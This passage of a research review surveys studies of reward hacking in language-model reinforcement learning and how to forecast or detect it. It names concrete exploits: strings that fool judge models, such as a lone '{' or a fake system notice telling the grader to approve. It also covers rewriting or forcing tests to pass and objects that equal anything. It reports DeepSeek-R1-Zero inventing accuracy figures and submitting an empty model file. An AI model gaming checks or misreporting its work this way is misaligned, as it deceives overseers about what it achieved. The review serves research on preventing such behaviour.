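The difficulty of the honest task also mattered. In a second set of experiments, the model wrote a short text that had to meet several requirements, and a hidden reward gave a bonus for the word "silver". When the visible reward required the text to meet every requirement, which the model almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half the texts by step 38. When each requirement earned partial credit, so that the model could improve gradually, reaching that level took 58 steps, or 77 with a slightly easier set of requirements. Hacking was also faster when the task was too easy, taking 47 steps. At both extremes, the hidden bonus accounts for most of the difference in reward between answers.

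Two attempts to discourage the exploit backfired. Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which rules out "silver", but the ban also made the honest task harder, and the policy used "silver" more. The exploit took over at step 41 instead of step 64 when the prompt included an instruction not to write about metals. The 3-billion-parameter version of the model showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Prime Intellect gives one figure per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Designers who add a rule against a known exploit should still check how it changes the honest task.

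### Why a policy finds some judge preferences late

Factors other than frequency also affect when a policy finds a loophole. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted preferences in a judge model. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges to score each answer. One assesses quality, and the other adds a bonus if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a certain format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of these four features on two sets of tasks, one testing instruction following and the other consisting of health questions.

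The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. Wang, Hao and colleagues place the start of exploitation at the point where the bonus begins to make the total score diverge from the quality score and the feature becomes common among high-scoring answers.

| Tasks | Planted preference | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
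| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It compares the odds that a good answer contains the feature with the odds that a poor answer does. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more typical of poor answers. Policies took longest to exploit self-praise, which had by far the lowest ratios. This is probably because training on the real task makes features of good answers more common and features of poor answers rarer, so the policy has less chance to discover a bonus for a feature of poor answers. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but within each set of tasks the order is exactly as this explanation predicts.

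The same model could produce all these features immediately when asked. In 300 trials per feature, it produced particular words 100% of the time, blessings 99%, self-praise 95% and the required format 66%. Inability therefore can't explain why self-praise took more than 450 steps. The policy had to produce it by chance before it could be rewarded for it.

A designer that can guess the preference has a clear advantage, because a few test answers would confirm it. The researchers took their four types from published work on judge bias, so a designer that knew this literature would probably try them all. It would then find the two loopholes that the policy never exploited, blessings in the instruction tasks and format in the health tasks. An unfamiliar preference would be much harder to find, since nothing would prompt the designer to test it.

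A language model can also spot an exploit by reading the training record. In CHERRL, an agent saw the tasks, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus, and compared early answers with later ones. It found the hacking in all six runs and placed the onset within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed half the runs. This kind of detection helps engineers stop a run, but only after the policy has found the exploit.

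### Models that cheat mainly when told to

Some policies barely learn to cheat even when they have many opportunities. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a collection of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier shows which passing answers are hacks. In the easiest type, a program passes if it includes a certain comment. In one of the hardest, the verifier computes the expected output from the same data it gives the program, so the program can change the data to a case it can solve. The problem descriptions include hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

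EleutherAI trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 in many ways, but the models were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one typical run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that rise was spurious, because some flawed verifiers had too few tests and passed honest but buggy programs. The policy was earning undeserved reward through these unintended gaps as well as the 26 types that the researchers had planted.

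The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found only about 35% of the new exploits, despite the hints. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Prompting a model like Qwen reveals far more loopholes than ordinary attempts do, and a prompted designer would have a long head start, though the head start would be much shorter for GPT-OSS.

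Other testbeds also help the policy. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and describes the available hacks in the policy's instructions, following an earlier study from Anthropic. A policy that cheats quickly under these conditions might not have found the exploit unaided.

What a policy has seen before training also matters. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in two files. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other contains the test. The model can write to both, so instead of solving the puzzle it can cheat by changing the target or making the test always pass. Of eight models trained with GRPO on this task, only two learned to cheat.

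The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, were cheats. Several models that had previously stayed honest began to exploit the test within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B still did not cheat. In a separate test with the number of examples held constant, models generally started cheating earlier when a larger share of the examples were cheats.

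The two kinds of training also led to different exploits. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to cheat without fine-tuning, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning examples, although the models also differ in size. A designer who noticed that both files were writable would have foreseen both exploits, but would also need to know what a policy had learned from to predict which one it would use.

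### A tendency to cheat

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares finished models on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data and training a small model on it, that can be solved honestly or with a shortcut. The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. DeepSeek-V3 used a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share an architecture and initial training, but V3's later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning.

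In one case, R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script and found that it required only three numbers and a model file, so it invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. In its written reasoning, R1-Zero described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

The gap between the two models reflects what they tend to do and is little evidence of what they can find. V3 had the same tools and could read the same files, but nobody asked it to look for shortcuts. It may have noticed some and not used them, as Qwen apparently does in djinn. A fair test of ability would be to tell both models to cheat and compare their success rates. Thaman likewise describes the benchmark as a measure of propensity, and calls the comparison observational because the models' later training differed in other ways besides the use of reinforcement learning.

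R1-Zero also wasn't trained on these tasks. Its higher rate suggests that reinforcement learning can leave a model with a general tendency to take shortcuts, which would raise its chance of finding loopholes in the next reward. V3's rates on four families of tasks, from 0.4% to 0.8%, are hard to reconcile with the sample, because a single exploit in a family's ten instances of six steps would give 1.7%. The overall gap is large enough that some error in these figures wouldn't eliminate it, but the breakdown by family deserves less weight.

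Harder tasks led to more cheating. When Thaman made the honest solution more laborious and left the shortcuts unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from zero to 1.8%, and R1-Zero's rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Sonnet's increase, taken by itself, could be chance, but no model's rate fell. An audit that runs the policy only on easy tasks may therefore underestimate how often the policy will cheat in training.

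### Training a hacker before the real run

If prompting and training find different loopholes, a designer can use both. One proposal is to do a preliminary training run, prompting the policy to look for unintended exploits, use them and label each one "CHEAT" with an explanation. Reinforcement learning then makes successful exploits more common, and engineers can find them by searching for the label. They check which exploits are real, repair the reward and continue until no new ones appear. The main run then starts with an ordinary prompt.

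This would combine the policy's many attempts with the designer's instruction to cheat. The djinn experiments suggest that the instruction would speed up discovery considerably, but the method's inventor had barely tested it and reports success in only one environment. The labels also depend on the policy recognising that it is cheating. A policy that gradually becomes more flattering because a judge rewards flattery may never label this as a cheat, and the 37% recognition rate in the study of regulations suggests that many other exploits would also go unlabelled.

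Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, avoid relying on the policy's own labels. Their rewards come from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. The method has two stages:

1. A *hacker* policy trains to earn high scores from the reward model, whose weights stay fixed. A small network called the *auditor* learns to tell its exploits from good answers by looking at the reward model's internal activity. The hacker loses reward when the auditor catches it, so each has to keep improving.
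2. The real policy then trains with the finished auditor. The auditor estimates how likely each answer is to be genuine, and the system reduces the reward for suspicious ones.

The auditor needs examples of exploits, but a high score alone doesn't show that an answer is one. Beigi and colleagues select answers from the hacker that score higher than the answer people preferred and differ from the rejected answer in an unusual direction within the reward model's internal representation. They check the examples of good answers against separate measures of the task. The theorem on training records shows that any guarantee requires information from outside the reward, and these measures provide some.

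The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on sycophancy and gaming. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means hard-coding outputs or manipulating tests in programming tasks.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
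| Auditor reduces the reward | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The method in the third row is closest to a designer's usual work, since it uses exploits found in advance to repair the reward before the real run. It removed nearly half of the gaming. The auditor removed more, probably because it can suppress suspicious answers without anyone correcting the reward model. Still, the final policy gamed the tests almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning. The auditor's weights stay fixed in the second stage, on the argument that an ordinary policy will put less pressure on it than the hacker did. The remaining gaming shows that this protection is incomplete.

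A hacker trained only to game programming tests also became more sycophantic, although it was not directly rewarded for sycophancy. An auditor trained on one problem helped to suppress exploits on others. Beigi and colleagues chose problems that were already familiar (sycophancy, excessive length and test gaming), and they had a way to measure each one. A hacker policy might also find an unfamiliar exploit, but someone would need an independent check to recognise it.

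## Forecasts tested by training: whether an audit names the loophole a policy will learn

An audit normally ends with a list of flaws. Researchers can turn that list into a forecast by recording in advance which flaw a policy will exploit, then test the forecast by training the policy. Lyu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind, using judge models that grade mathematics answers. Other researchers have tried to forecast which tasks will reward wrong programs, how far a flawed verifier will mislead a policy, and when a policy already in training will begin to exploit its reward. Some needed little more than the verifier, some also sampled the starting policy, and some had to query the policy repeatedly as it trained.

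### Seeding 14 known patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge model compared each response with the correct answer, and its verdict was the only reward. The researchers used four judges in the core experiment and held back three others to test whether the results carried over.

The 14 patterns came from two earlier papers on fooling judges, and none contains any mathematics. They include a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, a bare claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system notice telling the grader to approve. The researchers submitted a typical string of each kind to every judge as the answer to 471 problems, and the share accepted was that pattern's false-positive rate. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted "{" on 63% of the problems, while xVerify-0.5B-I accepted each string on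 at most 0.4%.

The untrained policy wrote such answers too rarely for a short run to reinforce them, so the researchers first taught it to write them. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the 14 strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these levels across three versions of the policy so that each string appeared at every level once. An exploit that a judge readily accepted was therefore common in one version and rare in another, which let the researchers separate the effect of what the judge accepts from the effect of what the policy writes.

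The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of the four core judges, the three versions of the policy, and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine tested the held-out judges on the hard problems, and three were controls without seeded patterns. Before training, the researchers sampled each starting policy to measure its propensities and recorded an exposure score for every pattern.

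### Exposure in a worked case

Lyu and colleagues state exposure per training step, as propensity times false-positive rate times the 256 responses in a step.

In one run, the judge accepted 90% of responses that claimed a proof without giving one, and only 61% of responses that claimed "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. An auditor who looked only at the judge would expect the policy to learn the claim of a proof. But the starting policy wrote that claim in 0.59% of its responses, and the claim about algorithms in 2.13%. The expected rewards per step were:

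- claim of a proof: 0.0059 × 0.90 × 256 ≈ 1.4
- claim of advanced algorithms: 0.0213 × 0.61 × 256 ≈ 3.3

The policy exploited the claim about algorithms first, from step 60.

This was one of six extra runs in which the researchers seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. The table gives the first of the two runs for each pair.

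| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Expected rewards per step | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of advanced algorithms | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| 1 | Claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | None |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| 3 | Claim of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | None |

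In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. Each onset fell within the range the researchers had recorded beforehand, but the ranges were wide (steps 44 to 153 for the first run) and every onset came earlier than the central estimate. These runs don't test patterns with nearly equal exposure, because the researchers trained a policy only if its leading pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the next. They also dropped one planned pair because sampling error could have reversed the order.

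### Which pattern came first

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 seeded main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it had the highest value on neither factor.

Getting all 12 runs right is far better than chance, since a random guess among 14 patterns would be right about 7% of the time. But the 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not independent. Lyu and colleagues also counted each starting policy once, including those from the two-pattern runs. Exposure predicted correctly for all nine starting policies, propensity alone for four, and the false-positive rate alone for two.

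The false-positive rate predicted whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all much better than it predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first. In the core runs, a randomly chosen pattern that a policy exploited had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen one that it did not 93.7% of the time, and higher exposure 97.4% of the time. A designer that can query the judge but not the policy can therefore dismiss most harmless patterns, because no policy will learn a string that the judge rejects. However, it will often be wrong about which of the remaining patterns the policy will exploit first.

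In four further runs, the researchers simulated a repair by automatically rejecting one pattern, and again recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In two runs they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as it had without the repair. In the other two they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited before, and another took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. A designer that can repair only one flaw may therefore gain very little time, even if it chooses the right one.

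### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, the policy learned none of the patterns, even at exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted the patterns about equally often on both sets, so the difference probably comes from how strongly GRPO reinforces each accepted exploit.

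Suppose the judge accepts a fraction q of a group of eight responses. The average reward is q, and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), using the common version that divides by seven instead of eight. An accepted response has a reward of 1, so its advantage is

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the exploit is the only one of the eight responses accepted, q is 1/8 and its advantage is about 2.5. If seven are accepted, its advantage is about 0.35. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

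A pattern must also pass the judge more often than the policy's average response, or its rejections will cancel out the reinforcement it gets when accepted. If the judge already accepts 65% of ordinary responses, a string that passes 61% of the time earns less than the average reward. This helps explain the one wrong prediction in the repair runs. The researchers expected the fake system notice to come first, but the judge accepted it on 30% of problems and accepted 26% of the starting policy's ordinary outputs, so writing the notice gained the policy almost nothing. Lyu and colleagues tried a score that subtracts the ordinary acceptance rate from the false-positive rate before multiplying by propensity, with a scaling factor. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, at 99.3%.

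*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), by another group, reached a similar rule with different tasks. It planted errors in an arithmetic verifier and found that the overall error rate was a poor guide to the damage. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the damage followed the planted trigger's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. A trigger based on the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while one based on the opening "Certainly" left it at 64.3%. The rule is more credible because two groups arrived at nearly the same quantity, though both already knew the exploits.

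### How long exploitation takes, and what follows it

Policies in the main runs collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before they began to exploit it, by the researchers' definition. This took roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, or about 140 steps at an exposure of 2 and 70 at an exposure of 4. On hard problems, the policy exploited some pattern in 12 of the 13 runs whose highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the 8 runs below that level.

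The same rule explains why the unseeded controls showed no exploitation. Even if a judge had accepted all 14 patterns, the natural propensities would have given an exposure of less than 0.03. At that rate, the rule predicts that exploitation would start at about step 10,000, or after 2.6 million responses. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and exploitation may start much later, since seeded strings became rarer when the judge did not accept them. But 2.6 million responses is only about half the size of the run behind DeepSeek-R1, so 300 steps without exploitation are weak evidence about training at full scale.

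Exposure describes the starting policy and does not reliably predict what happens after the first takeover. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other seeded pattern took over 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first. In every run with a second takeover, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one. The group's average reward explains this. At the start the judge rejects most responses, so the exploit that collects rewards fastest spreads. Once that exploit fills most of each group, the average reward rises to the rate at which the judge accepts it, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can earn a positive advantage.

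A higher acceptance rate can reinforce a pattern only if the policy still writes it. In the first run with pair 1, the claim of a proof disappeared from the outputs before its higher acceptance rate could make it more common. A designer should therefore use exposure to decide what to repair first, but should not ignore a rare pattern that the judge almost always accepts.

### Ranking flaws is easier than discovering them

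In this study, the researchers took the exploit patterns from published lists and taught the policy to write them, so neither the designer's side nor the policy discovered a loophole. Each forecast was a choice among 14 known families of exploits. The study counted an exploit only if it belonged to one of these families, so an unfamiliar one could never have come first.

Such lists also go out of date. Lyu and colleagues found that a newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. They did not train against it because no seeded pattern would have earned enough reward. The judge may well have other flaws, but an audit can test only for flaws that someone has thought of.

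An incomplete list of hacks limits repairs as well as forecasts. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, when a correction covered only a small part of the hacks present at the start, the total probability of hacking was still high at the end of training.

Chance also limits what an audit can forecast. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which 5 of 10 training runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Even a designer with a complete list of loopholes and exact propensities could therefore give only a probability that a run will go wrong.

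A designer could still use the method on exploits it had thought of itself. It would need to submit each one to the verifier and count how often it appears in samples from the starting policy, which doesn't require access to the policy's weights. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 samples, its exposure is at most 0.19 (at 95% confidence), about a tenth of the lowest level that led to exploitation in a main run. That would be reassuring for a run of 300 steps, but not for one of 10,000.

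### Forecasting where wrong programs earn reward

Zhang predicted which programming tasks would reward wrong programs, without having to think of any exploits. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs for each task from the untrained model and ran them against both the weak tests used as the reward and a much larger set of tests. Zhang defined a task's leakiness as the share of programs that failed the larger set among those that passed the weak tests. This audit needs samples from the policy and a second, stricter verifier. Most designers lack such a verifier, and a designer that had one could use it as the reward.

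The forecast was accurate. A task's leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of its rewards that went to programs failing the stricter tests, and 0.79 after adjustment for difficulty. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Zhang had registered the comparison in advance and found similar gaps with two other families of models. These figures overstate the number of wrong programs, though, because many programs failed for other reasons, such as a fault in the stricter tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 such failures from the first model and found a real error in only 48%.

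The main reason for this success seems to be that the policy kept making the errors it had started with. Training could have made them more common, because in about 12% of the groups that contained a passing program, every passing program failed the stricter tests, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs. But the errors had little in common. In the largest cluster that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single exploit to amplify.

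Lyu and colleagues had the opposite case, in which one short string worked on most problems. A per-task error rate can't distinguish the two cases, although the difference mattered a good deal in Li and colleagues' experiment with shared and isolated wrong answers.

The few clear misses in Zhang's audit were on hard tasks. In each family of models, the audit gave one task a leakiness of zero, but more than half of that task's rewards later went to programs that failed the stricter tests. The audit was based on very few passing programs for these tasks, because the untrained models had passed the weak tests only one to four times in 16 attempts.

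### An audit without the policy

A designer may have to judge a reward before anyone has chosen a policy to train on it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether auditing the verifier alone can predict what training will do.

The task is to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Each request has a few features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can check them all and list every minimal set of features that settles the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites all the features in one of these sets and no irrelevant ones, with penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. This makes the true reward exact for every response, whereas most studies of reward hacking have to estimate it.

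The researchers then built seven kinds of flawed verifier. Before training, they wrote explanations of known quality for 60 requests, including faithful, incomplete and padded explanations, and measured each verifier's *selection error*, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations (0.5 is chance). They also recorded whether each verifier was optimistic, meaning that its rewards were higher on average than the true rewards.

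They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier. Its true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, each comes from a separate run.

| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Overlooks unnecessary features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Gives credit for relevant features, with no deduction for others | 0.132 | 0.692 |
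| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| 15% noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule of the program | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | Relies on a model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

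The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Citing nearly every feature always passes this check, and the policy learned to do so, naming eight features in one case where three decided the outcome. On new cases, the verifier gave a reward of 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A noisy verifier lowered the true reward by about as much, but its own scores were also low, so engineers watching the training record would have had some warning.

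Selection error alone does not determine the damage. The outcome-only verifier had by far the highest selection error, yet others did more harm. It gave nearly every response full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal and the policy drifted instead of learning to cheat. The researchers accounted for this with a formula:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of steps with a learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for the rest, probably because an optimistic verifier draws the policy towards a particular bad behaviour. Forecasting the damage still requires a policy, because u has to be estimated from a short pilot run.

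### Which of these predictions held up

The timing of the predictions affects how much weight they deserve. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the padding before the run that produced it, but did not timestamp the prediction. They fitted the formula after the first set of runs, so its close fit to those runs is not a successful forecast. They informally expected the policy to hack the language model judge, and were wrong. Their audit of the judge was consistent with the harmless outcome, but they did that part of the audit after the training runs.

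The replication is a better test because they recorded seven sets of predictions before the corresponding runs, although they later amended two. They rewrote the training software and varied the model, its preliminary training and its numerical precision. The sufficiency verifier reduced the true reward in all 10 of these runs, and in 7 the reduction was more than twice its standard error. The recall-only verifier led to even more padding, as expected from an optimistic verifier that deducts nothing for extra features. Outdated rules and coarse categories remained nearly harmless in the configuration closest to the original.

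The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier reduced true reward by 0.218 in the first set of runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the replication. The formula's constants also fell to about a third of their original values or less. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trained weights and their numerical precision, and none accounted for the difference. They found that a model had to be fairly competent for the loophole to matter. The damage was indistinguishable from zero with a weakly prepared version of Phi-3.5-mini, and rose to 0.087 after better preparation. A verifier could therefore have seemed safe in a pilot with a weak policy even though a stronger policy would exploit it.

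The audit predicted which verifiers were dangerous, but the researchers had already thought of the exploit, padding, and included padded explanations in the test. An audit by a designer that hadn't thought of padding would have made the sufficiency verifier look safer than it was.

### Estimating exploits too rare to count

The remaining forecasts were made during training, with access to the model's weights. EleutherAI used *importance sampling* to estimate how often a model would use an exploit when the rate was too low to count directly. This method makes a rare event more common, then corrects the estimate to account for the change. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, had the copy begin a line of reasoning, and let the original model finish it. They weighted each resulting exploit by the original's probability of beginning that way, divided by the copy's. If the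 copy begins with certain words once in 10 attempts and the original would do so once in a million, an exploit that follows counts as 1/100,000 of an exploit.

The programming problems came from the djinn testbed, but the researchers trained the model on examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning. They then tested it on types of exploit not in those examples. The method's early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, it estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, while direct counting gave about 3 in 10,000.

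The trend in the estimates was more useful. Measured over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the 6 cases in which an exploit type later exceeded 10% of responses from the 10 in which it did not. EleutherAI considers this test too easy, because only 2 of the 10 negative cases came from the model trained on exploits. The method also requires examples of each exploit, so it can only track types that someone has already identified.

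The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write plausible reasoning that would lead to each exploit, and showed it a successful example. The forecasts were no better than chance when they used this reasoning instead of the copy's. The model produced an exploit 0.5% of the time after five words of Claude's reasoning, compared with 4.1% after five words of the copy's. A designer model may therefore understand an exploit and still misjudge how a policy would come to use it.

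The early exploits suggest a reason for this. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 35 of 56 exploits contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". The model had apparently been trying to solve the problem and wrote exploitative code by accident. Most exploits looked deliberate only later in training. A designer that imagines a scheming policy would therefore look for the wrong kind of behaviour early in training, when a warning is most valuable.

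### Asking the policy what it knows

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, questioned the policy itself. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a test harness that had three known loopholes. One let a program return an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with. At regular checkpoints, they showed the policy the same set of exploits and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other models graded the replies. The policy's score was the share of exploits for which it answered all three questions well.

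The policy learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones at about step 27, to predict what the tests would accept at about step 47, and to explain the exploits at about step 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, but the researchers chose this threshold for description, not as an alarm set in advance.

The score predicted later hacking even when the policy seemed to be behaving well. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high score reached 37% within 20 steps. Checkpoints with a hack rate of 15% to 30% but a low score reached only 25%. These results also fit EleutherAI's observation that hacking began by accident. At step 40, the policy's reasoning treated 82% of the known exploits as correct solutions. By step 200, that share had fallen to 14%, and the reasoning usually acknowledged that the output was wrong.

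In one experiment, the probes indicated which loophole the policy would exploit next. The researchers took a policy that was already hacking, closed two of the three loopholes and continued training. The policy concentrated on the remaining loophole, and its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before it used the exploit more often. Of these later forecasts, this one comes closest to naming a loophole in advance, but the researchers had planted all three and knew what to ask about.

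A high score does not make hacking inevitable. When the researchers switched to the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the score hardly moved. When they restored the flawed tests 60 steps later, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The policy had retained what it learned about the loopholes even while exploiting them earned no extra reward. An audit of a new reward should therefore account for what the policy learned from earlier ones.

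## Reports from real training runs: exploits that designers had not foreseen

Real training runs sometimes expose loopholes that nobody planted or chose in advance. In a well-known early case from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean racing well. The agent instead circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players on average without finishing the race.

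Such cases suggest that trained policies find reward loopholes that designers miss. The strength of this evidence depends on whether anyone had examined the reward beforehand and how hard the flaw was to see.

### Rewards written by a language model

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes another agent that went in circles, this time because of a reward written by a language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for small grid worlds, including DoorKey, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents seldom succeed by chance, so the model had to add rewards for progress along the way. One of its functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and completed the task in only about 5% of its attempts.

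The researchers call this failure reward flooding. They also found rewards in which the model had misread the interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions, and a few in which the bonuses were too small to guide the agent. Only reward flooding was an exploit, because the other failures guided the agent poorly without offering it undeserved reward.

Some of these could be found without training. Once the prompt fully described the interface, every reward function the researchers evaluated passed an automatic check for interface errors. Bonuses that are too small are harder to catch because the result looks like an ordinary failure to learn. Reward flooding showed up in training as a high reward with a low success rate, but the cause was a single line of code that a reader could have questioned.

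One experiment suggests that an earlier warning would have prevented many of the failures. Haiku revised its rewards after short trial runs, with different amounts of help. The table gives the final agents' success rates, averaged over ten runs.

| Information given to Haiku for its revisions | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the trial run | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and a general list of failures to avoid | 87.6% | 70.7% |
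| Results, the list and a diagnosis of the trial run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list needs no training run, yet it accounted for much of the improvement. The further gain from the diagnosis could be due to chance. Stronger models given a full description and the list often wrote a good reward on the first attempt. On DoorKey, agents trained on those rewards succeeded 99.5% of the time when DeepSeek V4 Pro designed the reward and 91.1% when Claude Opus 5 did. On KeyCorridor, the rates were 62.7% and 84.2%. These rates don't show whether the remaining failures were exploits.

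Some warnings about reward hacking were false alarms. The diagnosis included a warning whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Two simulated running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero and the warning appeared in every round. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On KeyCorridor, switching the warning off raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, though each condition had only three runs. A high reward with a low success rate is therefore a reason to check the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the agent has found an exploit.

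### A judge that accepted code instead of an answer

A more surprising exploit appeared in a verifier with several layers of checks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Meta for agents that use simulated phone apps, such as email, contacts and a calendar. The verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference list of correct actions. Fixed rules check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, a judge model (Llama 3.3 70B) is given the task and assesses whether the agent's text is equivalent to the reference text. The verifier also checks the order of the actions and, where it matters, their timing.

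In the search tasks, the agent looks up a fact, such as the city where most of the user's friends live, and reports it to the user. The final message is the only action that counts as a change, so nearly all of the reward depends on how the judge rates that message.

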